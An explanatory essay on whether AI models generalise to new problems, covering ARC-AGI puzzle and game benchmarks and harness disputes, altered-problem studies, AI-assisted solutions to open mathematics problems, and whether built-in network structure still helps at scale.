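Two other methods then raised the scores quickly. The first was test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before answering. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that all the top teams in the 2024 competition adapted their systems to each puzzle in this or a similar way. The best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The second method was training language models to write a long chain of thought. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in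 the GPT-family models".

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more reasoning steps, such as applying several rules in sequence. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The table shows how scores on the two versions changed over time.

| When | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
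| 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% | |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% to 87.5% | |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | | 24.03% |
| By March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner | | 91.25% |

The Opus figures come from Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches. They also found that the cost of a puzzle fell from $4,500 for o3 to $12 for GPT-5.2, which came out about a year later. Competition entries have to be far cheaper, because they run offline on limited hardware. The 2025 winner, a model with 4 billion weights from a team at Nvidia, cost $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). (A network with only 7 million weights, trained on ARC puzzles alone, reached about 8%, ARC Prize reported.)

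ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen's system won with 91.25% on the hidden part of the test (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). Four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize (Faisal, 2026).

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, built around an open language model with 176 billion weights that Frieder compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle separately. Each writes a program meant to turn the example inputs into the outputs, runs it and corrects it. A further step inspects the candidates and revises the answers. One of the final submissions also used weights that Frieder improved by reinforcement learning. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard,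 which Frieder credits to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

Like the 2020 winner, Frieder's system searches for a program that fits the examples, but people no longer have to supply the operations. The language model writes whole programs, so any concepts of rings, holes and symmetry it uses came from training. The designers still built in the cycle of writing, testing and revising programs.

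### Games without instructions

The grid puzzles give the solver all the evidence at once. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games in which the player has to gather the evidence, without being told the rules or the goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell.

In the game ls20, the player sees a maze, a small pattern in a corner of the screen, and a similar pattern inside a box in the maze. A newcomer might work it out like this:

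1. Pressing the direction keys moves one particular block, so that block must be the player.
2. A bar shrinks with every move. When it runs out, the level restarts and the player loses one of three lives.
3. When the block crosses a certain symbol in the maze, the pattern in the corner makes a quarter turn.
4. Entering the box has no effect while the two patterns differ. Once they match, the level ends.
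5. Later levels add symbols that change the pattern in other ways, so the player has to plan a route that gets everything right before the bar runs out.

Random key presses win the first level, which serves as a tutorial, about once in 355 tries. For levels in general, the designers set a limit of one win in 10,000 tries. They also checked that the games differed from one another, using a test much like Mingard and colleagues' compression measures of simplicity. For example, if two games each needed a 200-line solution program, but one program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both, the designers regarded the games as too similar.

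The scoring rewards efficiency as well as success. If a good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A model that matches the human on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck would score (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%. A low score can therefore hide a fair amount of progress.

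ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize kept only games that met this threshold, and six or more people finished many of them. The human baseline for each level also comes only from people who completed it, so 100% represents a capable player rather than an average one.

### From under 1% to almost 100%

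At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two newer models that had done no better. The models often correctly identified what an action did but built a false theory of the game around it. In ls20, for example, a model might see the pattern turn and conclude that the goal is to keep turning it.

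Scores then rose much faster than they had on the grid puzzles:

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December | 81.2% | |

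A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and runs its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter instead uses each company's own memory management tools, preserving the model's private reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations.

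With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. In Shanahan and Mitchell's terms, this looks like forming a concept from a few experiences and using it to work out what to do.

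Astra used few actions but was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. Chollet's definition also takes experience into account, and Astra's pretraining gave it far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The results therefore show that a model can acquire a new skill in few moves, but not that it learns efficiently by Chollet's full definition.

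Open systems that run offline also did well. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on these games with 72.56%. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, tests its guesses with short batches of actions. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files for later use. Its weights don't change during a game, so all the learning is stored in those files and in the model's current input.

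### What memory alone can change

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but did badly at simple games, which puzzled OpenAI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to the model lacking access to its earlier reasoning.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the change, adds that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, about 40 pictures would fill that space. The model could therefore lose the messages in which it had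 discovered a rule.

OpenAI turned on two settings available to any customer. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other replaced old messages with a condensed version instead of deleting them. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

The weights were the same in both tests, so forgetting explains part of the lower score. A person who lost all memory between moves, except for a few notes, would also struggle with ls20. Forgetting may also have contributed to failures on other tests, including Animal-AI, in which the models had to steer through a long series of pictures. But Sol still fell far short of the human baseline with its memory intact, so forgetting wasn't its only problem.

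The effect was even larger for Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Because that run had so little private reasoning to preserve, most of the benefit probably came from a fuller record of the game. Constantin also notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses.

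That criticism is fair, but Constantin's title goes too far. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra. Sol reached only 38.3% when it kept its reasoning, compared with Astra's 99.9%. Those two figures come from different sets of games, and ARC Prize has described the public set as easier than the private ones in one document and harder in another. Still, the model probably accounts for most of the roughly 60-point gap.

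### Is a harness built-in structure?

A harness that only preserves memory contains no knowledge of objects, games or goals. It is built-in structure, but like a notebook, it would help just as much with programming or bookkeeping. Other harnesses have much more built in.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, designed a harness called Schema. It requires the model to decide which parts of the screen are objects, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves by running it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema reached 99% on the public games, and with Sol it reached 95%. Schema is an explicit constraint in the terms of this dispute, because it requires objects, a predictive model of the world and a planner, though the language model fills in all three.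 Zeng, Wang and colleagues also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the average somewhat.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several similar systems that score 99% or more on the public games, at costs from $400 to about $3,000. These scores are hard to interpret because the developers could study the public games beforehand. To illustrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on them just by replaying human moves.

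The sharpest argument was over a harness from the company Symbolica. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on launch day the harness raised Opus 4.6's score on the public games from 0.25% to 36.08%, at about a ninth of the cost. In an online discussion, *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv passed on the developers' view that the harness wasn't specific to the puzzles, and Chollet replied that its prompts were "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific". He worries that a high score achieved with such prompts may measure the designers' intelligence instead of the model's.

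An experiment by ARC Prize supports him. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. So the model could read the screen and carry out a good strategy, but the strategy people had supplied didn't transfer. Chollet's rule, as Noqta reports it, excludes harnesses made for the benchmark and allows general settings that every customer can use. The Provider Adapter is allowed under that rule.

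Stronger models also seem to need less of this help. Tufa Labs won a prize midway through the 2026 competition with a light, general harness in which the model writes its own code. The team told ARC Prize that hand-crafted tools had made the model worse, and that their gains came from better base models and from giving the model the screen as an image. Astra wrote down rules and planned with them, although ARC Prize's harness contained no instruction to do so. These results are roughly what Sutton predicted, and they fit Goyal and Bengio's view that more training can substitute for missing structure.

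The weak point in this argument is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra learned the habit. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models. Chain of thought started as a way to prompt GPT-3, and companies later trained models to do it without being asked. If OpenAI trained Astra on examples of writing game rules as programs, the explicit constraint has moved into the training data, as it did in Lake and Baroni's exercises.

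### Practice on similar puzzles

The same secrecy makes it hard to tell how new the puzzles are to the models. A company can have a model invent thousands of ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a hidden puzzle may be so similar to one the model has practised that it hardly has to adapt. The winners of the 2025 competition openly used this kind of synthetic data, and o3 had trained on the public puzzles before its test.

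ARC Prize believes that leading models' training data includes a lot of ARC-AGI-1 and 2 material, whether or not the companies intended this. Its best evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC-AGI, yet the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as in the puzzles' colour code. This shows that Gemini recognised the format, though not that it had seen the answers.

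A model can still learn abstractions through practice. Uselis and colleagues' networks formed additive codes only after training on most of the combinations, and those codes then worked for the rest. Similarly, a model that has practised on a million puzzles may have learned concepts such as "inside" in a form that works for any grid. But practice also makes the test puzzles less new to the model, so 91% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026 is weaker evidence of far transfer than the same score would have been in 2020.

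ARC-AGI-3 is less open to this objection because its designers released only 25 games and deliberately made the 110 private ones different from them. But developers could still have made their own practice games in the five months between the launch and Astra's test. ARC Prize takes the sensible precaution of testing only widely sold models, on the theory that their makers have reasons to care about more than one benchmark, but this can't rule out practice.

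### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also get a new puzzle right for the wrong reason. In the ring puzzle, the loose digit is always larger than the ring's digit (2 and 1, 5 and 3, 6 and 4). A model that reads digits might adopt the rule "fill the hole with the largest number and erase that number elsewhere". It would get the test right, but if the loose cell had been a 1, it would have filled the hole with 4s. Someone looking at coloured squares would have no reason to think of this rule, because colours have no size.

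In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested whether models solve puzzles using the intended concepts. They used ConceptARC, a set of relatively easy grid puzzles grouped by concept, such as inside and outside or above and below. The models, which included o3, had to produce the answer grid and state the rule behind it, and the researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended concept. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface patterns much more often than people's did.

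When the models received pictures instead, their accuracy dropped sharply, but many of their rules were still right. In those cases, the models had found the concept but failed to draw the grid correctly. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate a model's grasp of a concept in one format and understate it in another.

The audit is limited because the rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer. The strongest models of late 2026 are also far more capable than o3. The finding applies most directly to the grid puzzles, where a wrong rule has to work on only one or two tests. In ARC-AGI-3, a player who misunderstands the game ls20 on the first level will probably run out of moves by the third, which combines several mechanisms. It is therefore harder to get a near-perfect score across dozens of games with rules that merely happen to fit.

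Researchers could check this by comparing the rules in Astra's shorthand with the games' code, level by level. The replays that ARC Prize publishes of its test runs would help. But the run that scored 99.9% is harder to audit than the one that scored 62.7%, because the adapter passes the model's private reasoning from move to move in a form that outsiders can't read.

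## Does the skill hold when problems are altered or have never been solved?

ARC-AGI's designers work hard to invent puzzles that no model has practised. Researchers can also test transfer by changing a detail in a familiar problem to see whether the model's method still works, or by posing a problem that nobody has solved, so that there is no answer to copy. Models from 2023 to 2025 often struggled with small changes. By late 2026, models were solving hundreds of open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics.

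### Adding in base 9

In most tests with altered problems, researchers take a problem that models solve well and change the names, the numbers, an irrelevant clause or a background convention. A general method should still work, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the model was relying on something narrower.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the conventions behind the tasks. They write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the problem and w is the set of background conditions. Ordinary tests vary x and keep w fixed, whereas these varied w. For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10. In base 9, the method is the same except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. Adding 5 + 6 makes one nine with 2 left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 82.

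There were 11 such tasks. In one, models worked with programs in "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In others, they judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or found chords on a retuned guitar. A model could fail simply by misreading the new convention, so each task came with an easier comprehension check. For arithmetic, the check asked which number comes next (in base 9, 40 follows 38).

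GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did substantially worse on the altered tasks, even when it wrote out a chain of thought. In arithmetic, some models' accuracy fell from almost perfect to almost zero. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in bases 9, 11 and 16 but did not close it.

The models were more accurate with more common conventions. All of them did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with a popular one. This looks like the effect of practice. But on most tasks the models did better than chance on the altered versions, and models that were stronger on the ordinary versions were usually stronger on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues therefore regard reasoning and recitation as the ends of a continuum.

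People are also quicker at sums in base 10 than in other bases. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, though they suspect that people could cope with the altered tasks given enough time. Some of the altered tasks may also have been inherently harder. A musician who has to name the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. So a drop in performance shows that a skill depends partly on practice, but the model may still have a general method.

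### Small kiwis and scrambled alphabets

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 school word problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one version to the next. Chance explains some of that variation. If a model gets 90% of such problems right, its score on a set of 100 will have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3 points, so it could score 85 on one set and 95 on another by chance. The strongest models hardly changed, with GPT-4o going from 95.2% to 94.9%.

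Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%. Even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, dropped from about 95% to 77%. In one problem, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. Nearly every number in a schoolbook problem matters, so using all of them is a shortcut that usually works.

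A longer exchange concerned letter-string analogies, such as "If a b c becomes a b d, what does i j k become?" In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy, including these. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols. For example, if the new alphabet starts b, t, a, m, k and "b t a" becomes "b t m", then "t a m" should become "t a k". People's accuracy stayed high, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply.

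Webb's group answered that the new problems required models to track each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models were known to be bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 number the letters by writing and running code, it solved the problems about as well as people did. That is a good reply to the claim that GPT-4 had no concept of a successor, but a weaker defence of the original result, because people needed no such tool. Lewis and Mitchell later found that GPT models also did worse on number grids, which involve no scrambled alphabet, when the blank was in an unusual place, though another change to the grids made less difference.

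By the time of GPT-4o, changing the names and numbers in a problem barely affected accuracy. Irrelevant clauses and unfamiliar conventions still lowered the accuracy of the best models these groups tested, but those models are now far out of date, so we can't tell from the results how much accuracy Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would lose. Rerunning the old questions wouldn't settle this, because newer models may have been trained on the questions and the years of public argument about them. A fair test would need conventions that nobody has written about.

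### Do models give up on long puzzles?

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed only the size of each puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the minimum is 7 moves for 3 disks and 1,023 for 10.

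Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small stacks but failed completely on larger ones. Near the point of failure, they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help much.

Alex Lawsen replied within days. He argued that the largest puzzles needed more text than the models could write, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same paper had no solution. When he asked models to write a short program that prints the moves, instead of listing the moves themselves, they got it right. He was correct about the river crossings, and researchers in Spain later found that models could solve very large versions that did have solutions. But the same researchers saw models fail on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. An eight-disk puzzle takes only 255 moves, which is well within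 the models' output limit.

A small chance of error at each step could explain much of this. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time completes 255 moves without a mistake about 28% of the time, since 0.995²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.28. For 1,023 moves, the chance is about 0.6%. Accuracy therefore seems to collapse on longer puzzles even though the model's grasp of the puzzle hasn't changed. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues supported this explanation in November 2025 by solving a stack of 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. They had a language model make one move at a time and used votes among repeated answers to catch mistakes. Their result shows that errors in carrying out a method can be controlled, but because they supplied the strategy and the division into steps, it doesn't show that the model would have organised the work itself. The program is weak evidence too, because the Tower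 of Hanoi is a standard example in programming textbooks.

In August 2025, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues made a broader claim, asking in their paper's title whether chain-of-thought reasoning was a mirage. They trained small transformers from scratch to apply two operations to short strings of letters, writing out the intermediate step. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so that FISH becomes SVFU, and the other changes the order of the letters. The networks made no mistakes on sequences of operations they had seen in training but almost always failed on new ones. They also failed on strings of a different length from those in training.

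Critics such as the engineer Sean Goedecke objected that we can learn little about large reasoning models from tiny networks with no experience of ordinary language. Like COGITAO, the experiment also offered very few operations to combine, so learning a general rule would have given the networks little advantage. The results show that writing out steps doesn't guarantee compositional generalisation, but a model trained on millions of different chains of reasoning may still have learned something general.

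### Open problems by the hundred

Unsolved problems avoid some of these difficulties. Nobody has to decide whether an altered version is as hard as the original, and a model can't have memorised the answer unless someone solved the problem long ago without others noticing. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) found that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of them changed because an older solution was found.

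That can't explain what happened in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026), using figures from the same analysis, reports that 95 of the top 300 were resolved in 2026, 88 by AI systems or people working with them and seven by people alone.

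The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that implies a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it on November 20 with the company's internal Claude models. Results like this make it hard to argue that AI solves only the easy problems. But a count of results "by or with AI" doesn't show who supplied the ideas, which matters for judging what the network has learned.

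djbinder found no support for the sceptical explanation that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim, as 9 refutes "every odd number above 1 is prime", and a machine can try many candidates quickly, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

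The largest single release, from OpenAI on October 6, had a similar share of counterexamples. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 among its 372 results, or 21%. Some of the same results probably appear in both counts, so the second isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results amount to a success rate of roughly 9%.

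### An old trick in two new places

A count doesn't show whether the models had new ideas, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas". One result is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes time proportional to n log n for n data points, and the new one replaces log n with (log n)^0.9999999999999. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon, since the saving is far too small, but the algorithm is interesting because it goes below n log n at all.

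Two days after the release, the mathematician Roman Sauer described a case that shows more clearly what was old and what was new, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favourite trick is to replace a manifold with "a certain measurable foliated object". A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does. A foliated object consists of many sheets or lines packed together, and "measurable" means that one can average across them.

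A circle gives a rough idea of why this helps. You have to cut a circle at least once to turn it into a piece of line, which is one cut per turn. Suppose you instead unroll the circle into an endless line and wind many such lines side by side around a doughnut, at an angle that stops any of them from closing up. You can then cut each line only about once every thousand turns, so moving to the larger object reduces the average from one cut per turn to about a thousandth of a cut.

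The construction comes from ergodic theory, which studies the average behaviour of moving systems. Sauer had used it with Sabine Braun in a paper about the curvature of manifolds, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in a second paper. He found the construction and both papers in the AI solutions to two of OpenAI's problems, numbers 207 and 335. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said the two problems "could not be farther apart".

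The tool was human and already in print, but the model recognized that it would work in two places where, judging by his reaction, Sauer hadn't expected it to. That is most of what Shanahan and Mitchell mean by abstraction, although the model did not have to form the concept itself. Sauer remarks that mathematicians, too, are said to have only a few tricks that they use again and again, and by that standard the model did what a good mathematician does.

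### The race for higher ranks

Elliptic curves are an example where the older human idea did even more of the work. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form

y² = x³ + Ax + B

where A and B are fractions or whole numbers. Mathematicians look for its rational points, which are solutions where x and y are both fractions or whole numbers. For y² = x³ − 2, one such point is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. If we draw the line that just touches the curve there, it meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), which is another rational point. By repeating steps like this, we can get from one point to infinitely many.

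On some curves, a single starting point isn't enough to reach all the others. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate the infinite families. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether ranks have a limit.

Quanta Magazine's *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record* describes the method behind the recent records. Noam Elkies sliced a complicated surface, called a K3 surface, into elliptic curves guaranteed to have a rank of at least 17. He then used a quick test to pick promising curves from millions. In 2006, he found one with a rank of at least 28, beating the previous record of 24. Zev Klagsbrun later wrote faster code that could examine tens of trillions of curves. In 2024, he and Elkies sliced the same surface differently and reached 29. The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) explains that the slicing guaranteed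 17 of the independent points and the search found the other 12.

Claude broke that record twice in August 2026. According to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell gave an internal version of the model a relatively simple prompt. They announced a curve of rank at least 30 on August 20 and one of rank at least 31 three days later. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) credits a later curve, of rank at least 32, to Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li.

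In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, covered the race to find elliptic curves of higher rank as an example of AI's current limits. Epoch AI had set rank 30 as a challenge in *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, hoping that an AI would solve it through "a useful new idea". According to the column, the central idea in the AI-assisted searches that raised the record was a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006.

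That does limit what the result shows about abstraction, but human experts had been following the same idea for those 20 years. Quanta wrote in 2024 that finding higher ranks would clearly take new ideas, but Claude's success suggests that the old idea had not been exhausted.

### Wide reading and many attempts

Models benefit from training on a vast literature and from making many attempts, and a sceptic could attribute all these results to those advantages. Few specialists in one branch of mathematics know the literature of another, whereas a model has been trained on much of it. But the papers on Sauer's trick were available to anyone with a search engine. Solving problem 207 still required recognising that they were relevant, when nothing in the problem pointed to them.

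Repeated attempts can turn a low success rate into a high one. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of working, 300 independent attempts will produce at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But if the proof takes 30 steps, with ten plausible options at each, someone choosing at random would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so 300 attempts would almost certainly all fail. To succeed 1% of the time, a model has to choose correctly about 86% of the time at every step (0.86³⁰ ≈ 0.01). These figures are invented, but they show why repeated attempts help only if the model is already good at choosing steps.

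The costs suggest that OpenAI didn't need enormous numbers of attempts either. Leech and colleagues report an average of "3 hours" of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation per result, which they put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. An earlier set of ten results from an unreleased version of Astra cost about $2,000 in tokens in total, according to OpenAI's statement in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Seeing the failed attempts would help, but OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results.

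The 9% success rate also needs careful interpretation, because the 372 solved problems are only the ones the model could solve, and they may have been unusually close to known methods. A fixed set of problems is less prone to this kind of selection. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported that in June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second batch of First Proof, a test by mathematicians. Most of the results in djbinder's count came later.

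Mathematics has another advantage in that a computer can check a formal proof, where every step is basic enough for a program to verify. Of OpenAI's results, 42% came with a complete formal proof. Experts used to need years to translate ordinary arguments into this form. By September 2026, a team of Claude agents could do it for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code, and by November in 30 hours, as Quanta Magazine reported. A model that can check its own work can discard its mistakes and keep going, which makes mathematics a favourable place to look for transfer. Success there may not carry over to work where nobody can check the answer so exactly.

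### Paid work with no answer key

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests that kind of work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. The average project had taken a person nearly 29 hours. In a typical project, the AI might receive a client's brief and some files and have to deliver a finished product. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's.

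In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An improvement this large across so many trades is hard to attribute to one narrow trick. However, the projects aren't a clean test of novelty, because companies have strong commercial reasons to train their models on similar work.

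Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, at least with a harness that preserved its memory, but it failed nearly four out of five freelance projects. Players can see when they have finished a level of a game, whereas a client's brief leaves much of the standard unstated, so the agent has to notice for itself that a drawing looks wrong or that a file won't open. Some of the failures may therefore have more to do with perception, tools or stamina than with a lack of concepts. Researchers could test this by giving the agent the professional's plan for each failed project and counting how many it then completes.

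## Does built-in structure still help when data is plentiful?

Even if general-purpose networks do well, more structured ones might do better with the same data and computing power. Researchers can check this by training both kinds on the same task and comparing them as the data or computation grows. In image recognition, the advantage of built-in structure almost disappears with enough data. In the physics of colliding objects, the advantage lasted at every scale tested. For molecules, researchers disagree about whether it shrinks or grows.

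### When the curves should cross

A constraint rules out some of the functions a network could learn, so the network needs fewer examples to choose among the rest. But if the constraint also rules out the best function, some error will remain however much data there is. Suppose two networks learn to recognise objects from N million pictures and make these percentages of errors (the figures are invented):

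structured network: 10 + 10/N

plain network: 8 + 40/N

With one million pictures, the structured network gets 20% wrong and the plain one gets 48% wrong. With 15 million, both get about 10.7% wrong. With 100 million, the plain network does better, getting 8.4% wrong compared with 10.1% for the structured one.

The curves cross only because the constraint is slightly false, which keeps the structured network from getting below 10%. If the constraint were exactly true, that network could also reach 8%, and the plain network would catch up but not overtake it.

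Convolution makes assumptions that are only roughly true of photographs. It treats every position alike, although the sky is usually at the top. It also starts with small neighbourhoods, although distant parts of a picture can be related. By contrast, a molecule's energy stays exactly the same when the molecule is rotated. So we might expect plain networks to overtake structured ones on photographs but not on molecules.

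The specialised operations used to build in structure are often slow, so a plain network may get through much more training in the same time on the same computer.

### Convolution on millions of images

The best-known case of a network with less built-in structure overtaking one with more as data grows comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). Its vision transformer cuts each picture into small squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a vector, and processes the sequence with a standard transformer as if the squares were words. The network can combine information from any two squares from the first layer on, and it has to learn which squares are neighbours.

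"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compares vision transformers with convolutional ResNets. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. On random subsets of a Google collection of 303 million pictures, a small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 that took about as long to run when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. The paper concludes that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

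The transformers also learned some of the missing structure during training. Their codes for squares in the same row or column became similar, and some attention heads in the early layers drew only on nearby squares, much as a convolutional filter does. This supports Goyal and Bengio's view that data can substitute for built-in structure.

Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) removed attention as well in *MLP-Mixer*. Their network, Mixer, alternates between plain layers that process each square and plain layers that mix information across squares. The table compares its accuracy with that of other networks, both on ImageNet and averaged over 19 tasks with 1,000 training examples each.

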